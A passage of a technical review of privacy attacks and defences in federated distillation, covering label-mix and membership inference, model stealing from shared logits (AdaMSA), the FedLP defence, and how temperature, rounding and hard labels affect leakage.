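Their attack estimates a client's mix of labels by averaging the client's probabilities over proxy inputs from all classes, as described in the first section. The table shows the server's largest error for any class on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. As in FedIOD's tests, a smaller $\alpha$ means clients' mixes of classes differ more.

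| Division of classes | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even ($\alpha=10$) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Moderately uneven ($\alpha=1$) | 14 | 11 | 10 | 20 |
| Very uneven ($\alpha=0.1$) | 18 | 16 | 14 | 57 |

The random guess is a weak comparison when classes are nearly even, since a server that assumed equal shares would also come close. The last row is better evidence because the server recovered very lopsided mixes to within 14–18 points. Even when the server got the exact shares wrong, it usually ranked the classes correctly.

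The server didn't need public photos of the clients' classes. Its largest error was 13–15 points, compared with 51 for a random guess, when it used CIFAR-100 photos as proxy inputs and the clients had very uneven CIFAR-10 data. This result makes it more likely that a client's bias towards its common classes would also show up on random inputs, though CIFAR-100 photos are much more like CIFAR-10 photos than noise is.

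FedMD leaked the label mix least on CIFAR-10, probably because its clients first train on the labelled public data, which reduces overfitting to their private data. This advantage mostly disappeared when CIFAR-100 was the public data. The leak stayed about the same from round to round because clients retrain on their private data before each exchange.

To test whether a client trained on a record, the server adds the record to the public inputs, and the client returns its model's outputs. The server needs reference models to compare these outputs with, but it has no data like the client's to train them on. Shi and colleagues found two substitutes. "Co-op LiRA" uses the other clients whose label mix looks similar to the target client's. "Distillation-based LiRA" trains 32 students on the target client's outputs for the other public inputs. These students behave much like the client's model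 on new records, but are often less confident on records that the client's model memorised.

This table shows the percentage of members found on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 1%, where guessing would find 1%:

| Reference models and division of classes | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other clients, nearly even | 22.2 | 22.0 | 20.4 |
| Students, nearly even | 20.9 | 35.8 | 32.7 |
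| Students, moderately uneven | 17.6 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| Students, very uneven | 9.7 | 12.9 | 7.2 |
| Students, very uneven, CIFAR-100 as public data | 7.8 | 11.3 | 5.6 |

Uneven data made the attack weaker because a client with mostly cat photos is confident about any cat, whether or not the photo was in its training data. Longer training made the attack stronger. In a test on DS-FL, it found 8% of members when clients trained for two passes per round and 15% when they trained for six. The type of image also mattered, and distillation-based LiRA found only 1–3% of members on small pictures of clothing, which are easy to classify.

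The papers on two earlier attacks on federated distillation report only average accuracy, so it is hard to tell how many members the attacks could identify with confidence. In FD-Leaks, a malicious client uses its own model as the shadow model, and the attack reached up to 75% balanced accuracy on CIFAR-100. GradDiff can be run by a client or the server with data similar to the victim's. On CIFAR-10, it reached 67% against FedGen and 79% against a system called FedDistill.

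Shi and colleagues' main results depend on the server's freedom to choose proxy inputs. They call this server honest-but-curious, but adding a suspect's record to the public data goes beyond reading the messages it receives. They also tested clients that refuse to answer on their own training records. In that case, the server distilled a student from the client's other answers and used the student's output on the record. This attack identified 4.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and asking about noisy copies of the record identified 4.2%. Both rates are far below the 20–22% that co-op LiRA identified when clients answered everything, but about four times the 1% expected by chance.

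Adding noise during training protected individual records but not the label mix. With DP-SGD, a client clips the gradient of each record and adds random noise at every training step, which gives differential privacy for single records. In DS-FL on nearly even CIFAR-10 data, the results were:

| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy | Members found at 1% false positives | Label-mix error (KL divergence) |
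|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 59.1% | 15.8% | 0.03 |
| Over 10,000 | 48.7% | 2.9% | 0.07 |
| Over 2,000 | 28.5% | 1.5% | 0.09 |
| 231 | 21.3% | 1.3% | 0.10 |

The smallest amount of noise stopped most of the attack, although a privacy budget above 10,000 guarantees practically nothing. That noise still lowered accuracy by ten points. The label-mix estimate stayed much better than a random guess, which had a KL divergence of 0.42 in this setting. This is consistent with record-level privacy, which hides whether one pneumonia patient was in the data. If half the patients had pneumonia, removing one of them makes almost no difference to the mix. Hiding the mix would take enough noise to mask a whole client.

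### Language models that learn from a teacher's feedback

In most distillation of language models, the student copies fixed texts, but in on-policy distillation it writes its own answers and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next word. The teacher can also see a reference answer that the student never sees. For example, a hospital might show the teacher doctors' confidential notes on a case and the student only the case description. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who knows a case and its notes can tell from the student whether they were used in training.

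Checking how probable the student finds the reference answer hardly helps, because the student never trains to reproduce it. On a maths model based on Qwen3-1.7B, this gave an AUROC of 0.516. AUROC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. Lu and colleagues looked for traces in text that the student writes itself:

1. The attacker gives the student the problem and the reference answer and has it write eight answers.
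2. The attacker trains eight reference models in the same way as the student, on similar data without the record.
3. For each word piece, the attacker takes the student's log-probability minus the highest log-probability that any reference model gives it. Call this gap $d$.
4. The attacker averages the gaps over all the answers, counting positive gaps in full and negative ones at 4% of their size.

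A positive gap means the student gave the word piece a higher probability than every reference model did. Only 7% of gaps were positive in the maths test, so a plain average would obscure them. The largest gaps came from members about 83% of the time.

Across 15 students trained on maths, medical questions or programming, the attack averaged an AUROC of 0.875, while the best older attack on each student averaged 0.614. Much of the improvement came from using the student's own text, since the strongest older method reached 0.826 on the same text. At a false positive rate of 1%, the new attack found between 21% and 74% of members. A version that uses the student's text without probabilities found 8–41%, but needed about 4,000 to 8,000 queries per record.

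Lu and colleagues assume the attacker has extensive knowledge, including the teacher, the original student and the training settings. For the Qwen3-1.7B maths model, the attack's AUROC fell from 0.916 to 0.772 when the reference models trained on a different collection of maths problems. The maths students trained on only 512 problems, about eight times each, which makes memorisation likely. But the medical students trained on 16,384 records, about four times each, and one of them was the most exposed of all 15 students.

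Lu and colleagues also tried to reduce the leak, either by training only LoRA adapters or by using DP-LoRA, which adds clipping and noise for a privacy budget of about 8. The table shows the attack's AUROC on Qwen3-1.7B students, followed by the percentage points that distillation added to each student's test score.

| Training | Maths | Medical questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.916, +5.0 | 0.967, +4.0 | 0.847, +0.6 |
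| LoRA | 0.646, +2.5 | 0.787, +2.5 | 0.659, +0.1 |
| DP-LoRA | 0.490, +1.7 | 0.504, +0.04 | 0.510, +0.07 |

DP-LoRA reduced the attack to guessing but removed nearly all the benefit of distillation on medical questions and programming. The remaining 1.7-point gain in maths is doubtful because it amounts to four extra correct answers out of 240, from 30 problems with eight attempts each. A stronger attack might still succeed, since a privacy budget of 8 formally allows much more leakage than this attack found.

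The attack doesn't carry over directly to DSL's number lists, because DSL's student learns from text about numbers and the server can't query the client's fine-tuned model. But the attack does show that a private answer can leak even when it is kept out of the student's training text.

### Comparisons with gradients, and random inputs

*Cronus* comes closest to directly comparing output sharing with weight sharing. It considers membership attacks on both kinds of system and argues that clients leak less when they share only predictions, because the attacker has no access to a model's internals. But it predates LiRA and measures attacks by average accuracy, so it can't show how many records an attacker could identify with confidence. Nobody seems to have run a modern test at low false-positive rates on the same clients and data under both kinds of sharing.

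Comparisons across separate experiments also suggest, as *Cronus* does, that sharing outputs leaks less about membership than sharing weights. Shi and colleagues cite an older attack in which a server that saw clients' weights inferred membership with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with up to 75% for FD-Leaks. But the attackers, networks and training differed, so the size of the gap means little. In *Cronus*, sharing outputs produced less accurate models than federated averaging. Its clients reached 80.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.4% for federated averaging and 66.8% for clients training alone.

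No one appears to have published a membership inference test of a system in which clients send only outputs on generated inputs or pure noise. GradDiff was tested on FedGen, but FedGen's clients upload weights. *Federated Learning on Virtual Heterogeneous Data with Local-global Distillation* (2023) found membership harder to infer from a model trained on condensed synthetic data than from one trained by federated averaging on the original data, but its synthetic data replace the training records rather than serve as proxy inputs.

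Random inputs from an agreed seed should at least block the strongest attacks on federated distillation, since the server can't insert the record it wants to test. Attacks like the one on the parrot would also be harder, because that attack relied on photos that shared a colour with the private one, and a random image is unlikely to resemble a particular record so closely. But a server in DSL collects outputs on thousands of inputs in every round, and many weak hints might together reveal whether a record was in the training data.

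A more promising attack would train a student on one client's outputs and run LiRA on that student. Fenoglio and colleagues, citing *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, warn that distillation may still reveal local information. But the student might not learn what the client's model memorised about an unusual record if that memorisation barely affects the model's outputs on noise. The attack's success would therefore depend on how faithfully the server can copy the client's model.

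## AdaMSA and FedLP: copying a client's model from its logits, and a defence

A server can copy a client's model by training another model on the logits the client sends, and the client has no way to notice. Wan and colleagues built an attack of this kind, AdaMSA (Adaptive Model Stealing Attack), and a defence against it, FedLP (Federated Logit Perturbation). AdaMSA's copies were about as accurate as the clients' own models, even when the public inputs were unrelated to the clients' data.

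### Training a copy on recent answers

The attack targets systems like FedMD, where clients send logits on public inputs. The server is semi-honest. It has the public inputs, without labels, and the logits each client sent in every round. It doesn't know the victim's architecture, weights or training settings, or what its private data look like, and it can't choose the public inputs.

The server trains its copy by ordinary distillation, with the victim as the teacher. A simple version uses only the logits from the last round. AdaMSA uses a weighted average of the logits from recent rounds:

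$$\hat p^{\,T} = \frac{\sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} t\; p^{\,t}}{\sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} t}$$

Here $p^{\,t}$ is the victim's logits on some input in round $t$, and $T$ is the current round. Wan and colleagues mostly used $T_0 = 3$, which covers four rounds. After round 30, rounds 27 to 30 get weights of 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.26, so the weighted average is almost a plain average. Including earlier rounds didn't help, probably because the victim had learned less at that point.

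The average requires the victim to answer the same inputs in several rounds. In FedMD as Li and Wang ran it, the server draws 5,000 public inputs at random each round. If the public set has 50,000 images, an input drawn in one round has a one in a thousand chance of being drawn again in all of the next three. The server could still train on all the different inputs it has collected, but nobody seems to have compared this with averaging.

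### How accurate the copies were

Wan and colleagues ran ten clients in three settings. In the first, each client had 30 private images of handwritten characters from the EMNIST dataset, and the public images were MNIST digits. In the other two, each client had 1,000 Google Street View photos of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The public images were photos from CIFAR-10 in one of these settings and from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet in the other. The researchers also tested public images drawn, without their labels, from the same dataset as the private ones. The table shows accuracy in percent on private images that the clients hadn't trained on.

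| Private images | Public images | Victim | Copy from last round | AdaMSA copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | Same dataset | 83.43 | 80.10 | 83.79 |
| Handwritten characters | MNIST digits | 82.97 | 79.43 | 82.68 |
| House numbers | Same dataset | 71.11 | 68.77 | 71.25 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photos | 53.57 | 52.21 | 53.78 |
| House numbers | Tiny ImageNet photos | 51.14 | 51.17 | 53.54 |

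In the fourth row, the server trained a network on the victim's digit scores for pictures of frogs and trucks, without using any images of house numbers. The network still classified house numbers as well as the victim's model did.

The copy could have a different architecture from the victim. A small network with two convolutional layers reached 75.3% when it copied AlexNet, a much larger network that scored 75.1%. When Wan and colleagues divided the classes unevenly between clients, the copies scored within about one percentage point of their victims.

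The copies also started from different random weights than the victims. In the ghost-output experiment, that stopped the student from learning anything. It probably didn't matter here because the victims sent class logits instead of ghost outputs, and because photos of frogs contain edges and curves that a house-number classifier responds to. Wan and colleagues didn't try random inputs. I expect a server without the client's starting weights to do much worse on noise, but in Distributed Subliminal Learning (DSL) the server has those weights.

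Accuracy is a loose measure of how well someone has copied a model. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates accuracy, how often the copy is right, from fidelity, how often it gives the same answer as the victim, mistakes included. In the fourth row of the table, the victim and the copy are each right on about 54% of the photos. Two models with those scores could agree on as few as 7% of photos. The real figure must be far higher, since the copy learned from the victim, but the experiments don't measure it.

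Wan and colleagues think averaging over rounds helps because the victim's recent answers act like the answers of several slightly different models, which together generalise better than one. If so, averaging makes the copy better at reading house numbers without necessarily making it more like the victim, since a copy that is more accurate than the victim can't be reproducing all of the victim's mistakes.

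The experiments also don't show that the server learned anything specific to one client. In the main tests, each client had a random tenth of the same data, and all trained towards the same average. A student trained on that average would probably have scored about as well as a copy of any one client. A better test would give one client a skill that the others lack and check whether only the copy of that client has it.

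### Inputs that teach more reveal more

Wan and colleagues also prove a bound that links the risk to how far the public data are from the private data. They imagine a set of proxy inputs in which a fraction $\alpha$ comes from the same distribution as the private data and the rest from somewhere else. A copy's error on this mixture is the weighted average of its errors on the two parts:

$$\epsilon_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\,\epsilon_{\text{priv}} + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon_{\text{pub}}$$

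The error on the mixture therefore differs from the error on private data by $(1-\alpha)$ times the gap between the two parts. A standard result on moving models from one kind of data to another limits that gap, which gives

$$|\epsilon_{\text{mix}} - \epsilon_{\text{priv}}| \le (1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\, d(\mathcal{D}_{\text{priv}}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{pub}}) + \lambda\right).$$

The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 2 and measures how much the rate of disagreement between two models of the same family can differ between the two kinds of data. If some pair of models disagrees on nearly every house number and almost no frogs, $d$ is close to 2. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that a single model can achieve on both kinds of data.

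Suppose $d = 1.6$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, so the bracket is 1. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a copy that is wrong on 10% of the proxy inputs is wrong on at most 20% of the private data. With $\alpha = 0$, the limit is 110%, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 100%. The bound therefore shows that a client is at risk when the proxy inputs resemble its data, but it doesn't rule out a good copy when they are unrelated. The CIFAR-10 row shows that the copy can be as good as the victim even then.

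The bound is also awkward to apply to images of frogs, because no digit is the correct label for a frog. One way around this is to treat the victim's predictions as correct. Then $\lambda$ is zero if the copy's family of models includes the victim. The bound now limits how often the copy disagrees with the victim on private data, so it measures fidelity, which is arguably more useful to bound.

In the experiments, raising $\alpha$ improved both the clients' models and the copies. In the house-number experiment, switching from only CIFAR-10 photos to only house numbers raised the accuracy of both the victim's model and its copy by 17.5 points. Wan and colleagues conclude that usefulness and risk increase together, since more informative logits help both the other clients and the spy.

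I think this is right about copying, but it follows almost automatically from how they measure risk. They define the privacy loss as the copy's accuracy, so if the copy always matches the victim, anything that improves the victim also increases the privacy loss. Clients could avoid this only if something in the logits helped the group but not a server studying one client.

### When a copy does harm

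In several of these systems, the server is supposed to end up with a good model. FedIOD's server trains the final model itself, and Fenoglio and colleagues describe DSL as a way for a coordinator to distil the clients' knowledge into one shared model. A hospital that joins such a project has agreed to let the server train a model to read its kind of scan, so an accurate student model isn't a leak.

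In FedMD, by contrast, each party keeps its own model private and may regard it as intellectual property. Suppose three banks use FedMD to improve their fraud detectors and a fourth company runs the server. If that company can copy the best detector, it gets the model without paying the development costs.

A copy can also help someone attack the original. Jagielski and colleagues call this motive reconnaissance, as opposed to theft. A fraudster with a copy of a bank's detector could try thousands of fake transactions on it in private and send the bank only those that pass. This needs fidelity, because a copy that catches just as much fraud but makes different mistakes is a poor guide to what the bank will miss.

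A server entitled to a shared model isn't necessarily entitled to a copy of each client's model. One hospital's model may reveal that its doctors rarely diagnose a certain condition, or that most of its patients have another. An average across hospitals would obscure these details, but separate copies would let the server compare hospitals.

### From a copy to the records

Wan and colleagues argue that a stolen model could be a first step towards gradient-based attacks or membership inference. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of attacks on federated learning, similarly says that copying a model doesn't directly threaten clients' data but can enable attacks that do.

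A copy of the client's model doesn't make gradient inversion possible, because the attacker still lacks the gradient of the private batch. The copy's weights will also differ from the client's. Jagielski and colleagues point out that if you double the weights going into a ReLU unit and halve those coming out, the network's outputs don't change, so nobody can recover the exact weights from outputs alone. Knowing the starting model, as in DSL, greatly narrows the range of weights the client could have.

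Membership inference can work on a copy of a client's model as long as the copy is confident about the same records as the original. When clients in Shi and colleagues' tests withheld outputs for their own training records, the server could still identify a few of those records by querying a distilled copy, but far fewer than by querying the clients directly. A copy therefore keeps traces of individual records but loses most of the membership signal.

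Such copies have limited fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best copy gave the same answer as the victim only 93.4% of the time, even though the attacker had all of the victim's training data and its training settings. The disagreements may well fall on the unusual records that are easiest to identify as members, because training runs differ most on those records.

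Some attacks work better with simpler models. Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, consider an attacker who knows most of a person's record, including the outcome the model predicts, and wants one missing yes-or-no fact, such as whether the person smokes. The attacker tries both values in the model and keeps the one that fits the outcome better. For a linear model with mean squared error $E$ on the client's records, and a weight $\theta_s$ on the missing fact, they prove that

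$$\text{share of correct guesses} \ge 1 - \frac{4E}{\theta_s^2}.$$

The attacker can guess wrong only if the model's error on that record is at least half of $\theta_s$, and few records can have an error that large if the average error is small. If smoking adds 4 to the predicted value and $E = 1$, the attacker gets at least 75% of the records right.

A model trained only on the client's data fits those data best, so it is the best one to attack. In a test on income data, Diana and colleagues found that having this model could make an attacker's guesses up to 30 points more accurate. Their attackers saw the weights that clients exchanged. But a linear model with $d$ weights and a bias is fully determined by its outputs on $d+1$ suitable inputs, so a client that sent those outputs would reveal as much as by sending the model itself. For linear models, at least, a copy makes it possible to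 attack the records. For deep networks, the evidence so far shows little beyond a modest membership signal.

### FedLP: shifting one logit

Companies that sell access to a model face the same problem, and some defences answer queries in a way that trains a copy badly. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes one called Prediction Poisoning. It changes the probabilities so that the copier's training step points as far as possible from the direction it should take. FedLP applies a similar idea to logits, and each client does this in every round:

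1. It draws one random number $Z$ from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. For each class $j$, it works out how much the copier's gradients would change if it added $Z$ to the logit for that class on every public input.
3. It picks the class with the largest total change, adds $Z$ to that logit on every input, and sends the result.

The client can't see the copier, so it uses its own model from the previous round as a stand-in. With $s$ for the softmax and $J(x_i)$ for the rate at which each output changes with each weight, the total in step 2 is

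$$D_j(Z) = \sum_i \big\| J(x_i)^\top \big( s(p_i) - s(p_i + Z e_j) \big) \big\|,$$

where $e_j$ is 1 for class $j$ and 0 for the others. If $Z$ is 0.5 and the most disruptive class is 7, the client adds 0.5 to its score for 7 on every image that round, whether the image shows a frog or a truck.

Wan and colleagues compared FedLP with adding Gaussian or Laplace noise to the logits. On handwritten characters, when each defence held the copy to 70% accuracy, the clients' models lost about 8 points less accuracy with FedLP than with noise. In their main experiments, noise left the client's model and the copy about equally accurate (74.7% and 74.8% with Gaussian noise). If that also holds when the copy is at 70%, noise leaves the client with a model no better than the copy, while FedLP leaves it with one about 8 points better.

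The results on house numbers are much less encouraging. With FedLP set so that the server's copy reached 61% accuracy, the clients lost about 12 points from their unprotected 71.1%, which puts the victim near 59%, below the copy. FedLP may still have done better than noise there, as Wan and colleagues report.

They also prove that, for small shifts, FedLP disturbs the estimated copier's gradients at least as much as noise spread over all the classes. The comparison gives both methods the same expected sum of absolute changes to the logits. This favours FedLP, because a single large change has a larger sum of squares than many small ones. But their limit on how far the changes distort the clients' training also depends on the sum of squares. With ten classes, that sum is a tenth as large for the noise as for FedLP, so equal total change doesn't mean equal distortion of the clients' training.

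The scale of the noise is also hard to interpret. Wan and colleagues give it as 0.01 in the main experiments. Their theorem implies that changing the logits by that much moves the training targets by at most 0.000025 in KL divergence, yet clients lost 8 or 9 points on handwritten characters when the noise was added. They may have rescaled the logits first. A client using FedLP would have to find a suitable $\sigma$ by experiment.

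### Undoing the shift

FedLP adds the same number to the same logit on every input, so its effect is probably easy to remove. A network's last layer usually adds a constant, called a bias, to each class's logit. A copy trained on the shifted logits can therefore fit them perfectly by matching the victim's model except for one bias, which is off by $Z$. The server then has to correct only that bias. Hinton and colleagues made a similar correction to a student model trained without any images of the digit 3, raising its bias for that class.

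To estimate $Z$, the server could compare the client's average logit for each class with its average in earlier rounds, or with other clients' averages. A sudden jump in one class on every input would stand out unless ordinary training moves the averages by as much. AdaMSA already reduces the noise, because FedLP draws a new $Z$ each round and averaging four of them halves their standard deviation, even if the client picks the same class every time. In about 8% of rounds, the magnitude of $Z$ is less than a tenth of $\sigma$, which gives almost no protection.

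Averaging also helps the honest clients, which may be why FedLP works at all. With ten clients, the standard deviation of the shifts in the group average is at most about a third of that of each client's own shifts. The honest clients train on that average, while a server copying one client gets the full shift. With two or three clients, this advantage would mostly disappear.

Wan and colleagues tested FedLP against AdaMSA, but not against a server that knows about FedLP and tries to correct for it. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing defences like this, which alter predictions, can't effectively stop the newest attacks that adapt to them. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes one such attack, which averages the victim's answers over several altered versions of each input to smooth out the changes. Averaging wouldn't remove a constant shift, but a constant shift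 is even simpler to correct.

FedLP gives no formal guarantee either. Its theorems concern the copier's gradients and the distortion of the clients' training. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that disturbing the gradients doesn't directly determine how well the attack works. The method also doesn't limit what the logits reveal about a record. The client uses its own privately trained model to choose which class to shift, so the choice might reveal something about its data.

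Secure aggregation looks like a more direct defence, because AdaMSA needs an individual client's logits, but Wan and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison. In FedMD, the server could still distil a model from the averaged logits, which would give the server's operator the group's combined skill.

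## Temperature, hard labels and rounding: what each output transformation lets through

Clients in federated distillation usually transform their logits before sending them, for example by applying a softmax, changing the temperature, rounding or keeping only the top class. The server may then average the results over clients. Designers mostly choose these output transformations to improve accuracy or reduce traffic, but the choice also affects how much private information leaks. A transformation that uses only the logits can remove information about the private records but can't add any. FedLP doesn't quite fit this description, because it also uses the client's private model to pick which logit to shift.

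### How much each transformation keeps

The softmax removes very little. Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum in the softmax's denominator, so a server that knows the temperature can work out every gap between logits:

$$z_i - z_j = T \ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

The server can't recover a constant added to all the logits, but such a constant doesn't change the predictions. If the server doesn't know the temperature, it can still recover the differences between logits up to a common factor.

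Changing the temperature therefore hides nothing if the client sends enough digits. The server can compute the gaps and apply any temperature. Other transformations permanently remove information. The table shows what remains for a ten-class classifier and gives an upper limit on the information in one answer.

| What the client sends | What the server can recover | Bits per input, at most |
|---|---|---|
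| Logits, 32 bits each | Every score | 320 |
| Softmax probabilities, known temperature | Every gap between scores | 288 |
| The three largest probabilities | Gaps among three classes, and the total probability of the rest | 103 |
| All ten probabilities, to two decimals | Approximate gaps, except for very unlikely classes | 67 |
| The ranking of the classes | Their order | 22 |
| Hard label | The top class | 3.3 |

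The softmax row is lower than the first row because ten probabilities that add up to 1 contain only nine independent numbers. A hard label carries at most $\log_2 C$ bits for $C$ classes.

A few bits can still do harm. One bit is enough to reveal whether a certain patient's record was in the training data. The limits also add up over inputs, so 5,000 hard labels can carry up to 16,600 bits per round.

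Averaging over clients differs in that it mixes each client's information with other clients'. In FedMD, the server sees every client's scores before averaging them, which makes Shi and colleagues' attacks possible. Secure aggregation would leave the server with only the average, though a single unusual client would still affect it. A client that receives the average can also subtract its own scores, so if only two clients take part, each can work out the other's scores exactly.

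### Why a higher temperature helps a coarse message

Temperature does matter when the client rounds its probabilities. Suppose a client's logits for three classes are 6, 2 and 1, so the gaps are 4 and 1, and it sends probabilities rounded to two decimals. The server uses the formula above to recover the gaps:

| Temperature | Probabilities sent | Recovered gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.01 | 3.89 and 0.69 |
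| 4 | 0.60, 0.22, 0.17 | 4.01 and 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.99 and 0 |

At temperature 1, the two smaller probabilities keep only one significant digit each after rounding, which distorts their ratio. At temperature 4 they keep two, so the server can recover the gaps between the logits almost exactly from a message of the same length. Raising the temperature too far makes the probabilities so similar that rounding hides their differences.

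At temperature $T$, a rounding error of $\delta$ in a probability $p$ causes an error of roughly $T\delta/p$ in the logit. Rounding to two decimals makes $\delta$ at most 0.005. For the least likely class in the example, the largest logit error is then about 0.76 at temperature 1, 0.12 at temperature 4 and 1.5 at temperature 100. The best temperature is usually about as large as the logit gaps the server wants to recover.

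A client can reveal less by combining a low temperature with coarse rounding. If its top probability is above 0.995 at temperature 1, rounding to two decimals gives 1.00 for that class and 0.00 for every other class, which is equivalent to a hard label.

The temperature also affects how much a student learns from unrounded outputs. *ADS-C* (2026), which tests a defence against copying classifiers, used teachers so confident that a student learned almost nothing from their probabilities beyond the hard label. Students trained on probabilities softened with a higher temperature gained 4.7 percentage points over those trained on hard labels. Jagielski and colleagues' membership attack on students also worked slightly better at higher temperatures, perhaps because those students had learned more from the teacher's small scores. A server that receives unrounded probabilities can soften them itself,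 so a client can't limit what the student learns by choosing a low temperature.

### Soft labels that reveal other records

Models can memorise labels that follow no pattern, such as which patients reacted badly to a drug for reasons nobody understands. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether a teacher's soft labels for some records reveal the memorised labels of others. They assigned random labels to random points and trained a teacher until it got every label right. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for some of the points and tested it on the rest. Because the assigned labels were random, knowing some of them could not help predict the others.

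In one example with 20 classes, a student trained on soft labels at temperature 20 for 60% of the points. It gave the correct label for about 66% of the points it hadn't seen. A student trained on hard labels got about 6% right, and guessing would get 5%.

The soft labels leak because the teacher stores all its labels in the same weights, so each memorised label slightly changes the outputs for other points. A student that matches enough of these outputs computes nearly the same function as the teacher, and so also reproduces the labels the teacher memorised. An attacker who knows a patient's other details could then enter them into the student and read off the diagnosis.

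The simplest case is a two-class linear model. It has one weight for each of its $d$ input values, so its logits on $d$ independent inputs determine all the weights. Behrens and Zdeborová tested this with $d = 1{,}600$ and a teacher that had memorised about 2,000 labels. A student that saw the teacher's logits for 80% of the points correctly predicted at least 99% of the hidden labels. With logits for somewhat fewer points, it recovered some of the hidden labels but not all.

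A linear teacher on $d$-dimensional inputs can memorise at most about $2d$ random labels. A student needs soft labels for about $d$ of the teacher's points to recover the other labels, so it must see at least about half of the points. This share should be smaller when there are more classes, because the teacher can memorise many more labels. The student still needs only about $d$ points, since each soft label contains more numbers.

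Behrens and Zdeborová also tested larger models:

- A network with one hidden layer and 100 classes sometimes recovered all the hidden labels. In one setting, the student's accuracy first levelled off and then jumped to 100% on both the points it had seen and the hidden ones. Before the jump it had memorised soft labels, and afterwards it matched the teacher.
- A GPT-2 language model memorised 6,000 sequences of random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random classes. Students that saw 20%, 50% and 80% of the soft labels got 21%, 52% and 65% of the hidden classes right. Guessing would get 0.1%.
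- A small transformer, the type of network used for language models, learned to add two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. Behrens and Zdeborová stopped one teacher when it had memorised its 3,830 sums but hadn't worked out the rule. At temperature 10, students that saw enough of its soft labels got all its other memorised sums right. On sums that the teacher had never seen, they did no better than the teacher.

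At a temperature of 0.1, the transformer's soft labels were nearly hard labels, and the students' results no longer depended on what their teacher had learned. Some students eventually learned the rule on their own. At a temperature of 10, students copied the teacher's function and so also failed to learn the rule.

In the network with 100 classes, replacing only the lowest value in each soft label with zero badly hurt students that would otherwise have recovered the teacher. In another test, the student saw no examples of one class but still recognised most of the withheld points, because the soft labels for other classes included scores for it. Hinton and colleagues had seen much the same when they withheld handwritten 3s. When Behrens and Zdeborová instead kept the class's examples but removed its scores from the other classes' soft labels, accuracy on the class collapsed. They suggest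 that sending only the top few scores may block this kind of leak.

These experiments make hard labels look safer than they are, because the students were trained only on the teacher's outputs for its own training points. On those points, the hard labels are the random labels the teacher memorised, and they reveal nothing about the other points. On new inputs, the teacher's top class depends on decision boundaries shaped by all the memorised points, so even hard labels would reveal something about those points.

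The students' inputs also differ from those in Distributed Subliminal Learning (DSL), where clients send outputs on fresh random inputs instead of private records. This makes no difference for the linear model, because any $d$ independent inputs reveal the weights. Nobody seems to have tested whether it matters for deep networks. Behrens and Zdeborová used synthetic data and mostly small models, and they call their findings a proof of concept.

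### Comparing weights, soft labels and hard labels

*Little is Enough* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues, 2023) compares the three kinds of message in one set of experiments. It introduces FedCT, in which clients send hard labels for public inputs. The server takes a majority vote on each input, and clients add the inputs and their winning labels to their own training data. Because clients exchange only labels, they can use models that ordinary distillation can't train, such as decision trees.

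The experiments divided the data evenly among five clients and measured the leak with a membership attack, on which guessing scores an AUROC of 0.5. Distributed distillation exchanges soft labels, while in PATE, which the next section describes, models vote with hard labels.

| What clients share | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Attack AUROC over five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (federated averaging) | 77% | 0.71–0.76 |
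| Soft labels (distributed distillation) | 70% | 0.59–0.63 |
| Hard labels (PATE) | 69% | 0.58–0.60 |
| Hard labels (FedCT) | 77% | 0.51–0.53 |

FedCT did as well as federated averaging on CIFAR-10 and leaked almost nothing to this attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a client sent about 12 kB per round instead of 2.6 MB.

Hard labels alone don't explain FedCT's low leakage, because PATE also uses them and leaked about as much as the system with soft labels. FedCT's clients train on many public images as well as their private ones, which probably reduces each private record's influence. A cleaner test would keep the training the same and change only what is shared.

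Abourayya and colleagues acknowledge that their average privacy measurements can misjudge the risk for the most exposed records. They also report a membership-attack AUROC of 0.62–0.71 for federated averaging with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This looks inconsistent with the stated guarantee, which would limit any such attack to about 0.525. The stated budget may cover only one round, or the noise may have been too small.

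Attacks in *Selective Knowledge Sharing for Privacy-Preserving Federated Distillation without A Good Teacher* rebuilt worse images from hard labels than from soft ones. Images rebuilt from weights were clearer than either, but the attack on weights used a different method, so that comparison is less direct.

That paper also shows how much hard labels can reduce accuracy. Ten clients shared MNIST digits, and the table gives their average accuracy in percent. In Selective-FD, the paper's own system, clients don't share outputs for inputs that look unlike their private data.

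| Digits held by each client | FedMD, hard labels | FedMD, soft labels | Selective-FD, hard labels | Selective-FD, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18.9 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 94.7 |
| Two | 26.8 | 95.2 | 86.8 | 96.3 |
| All ten, evenly | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 |

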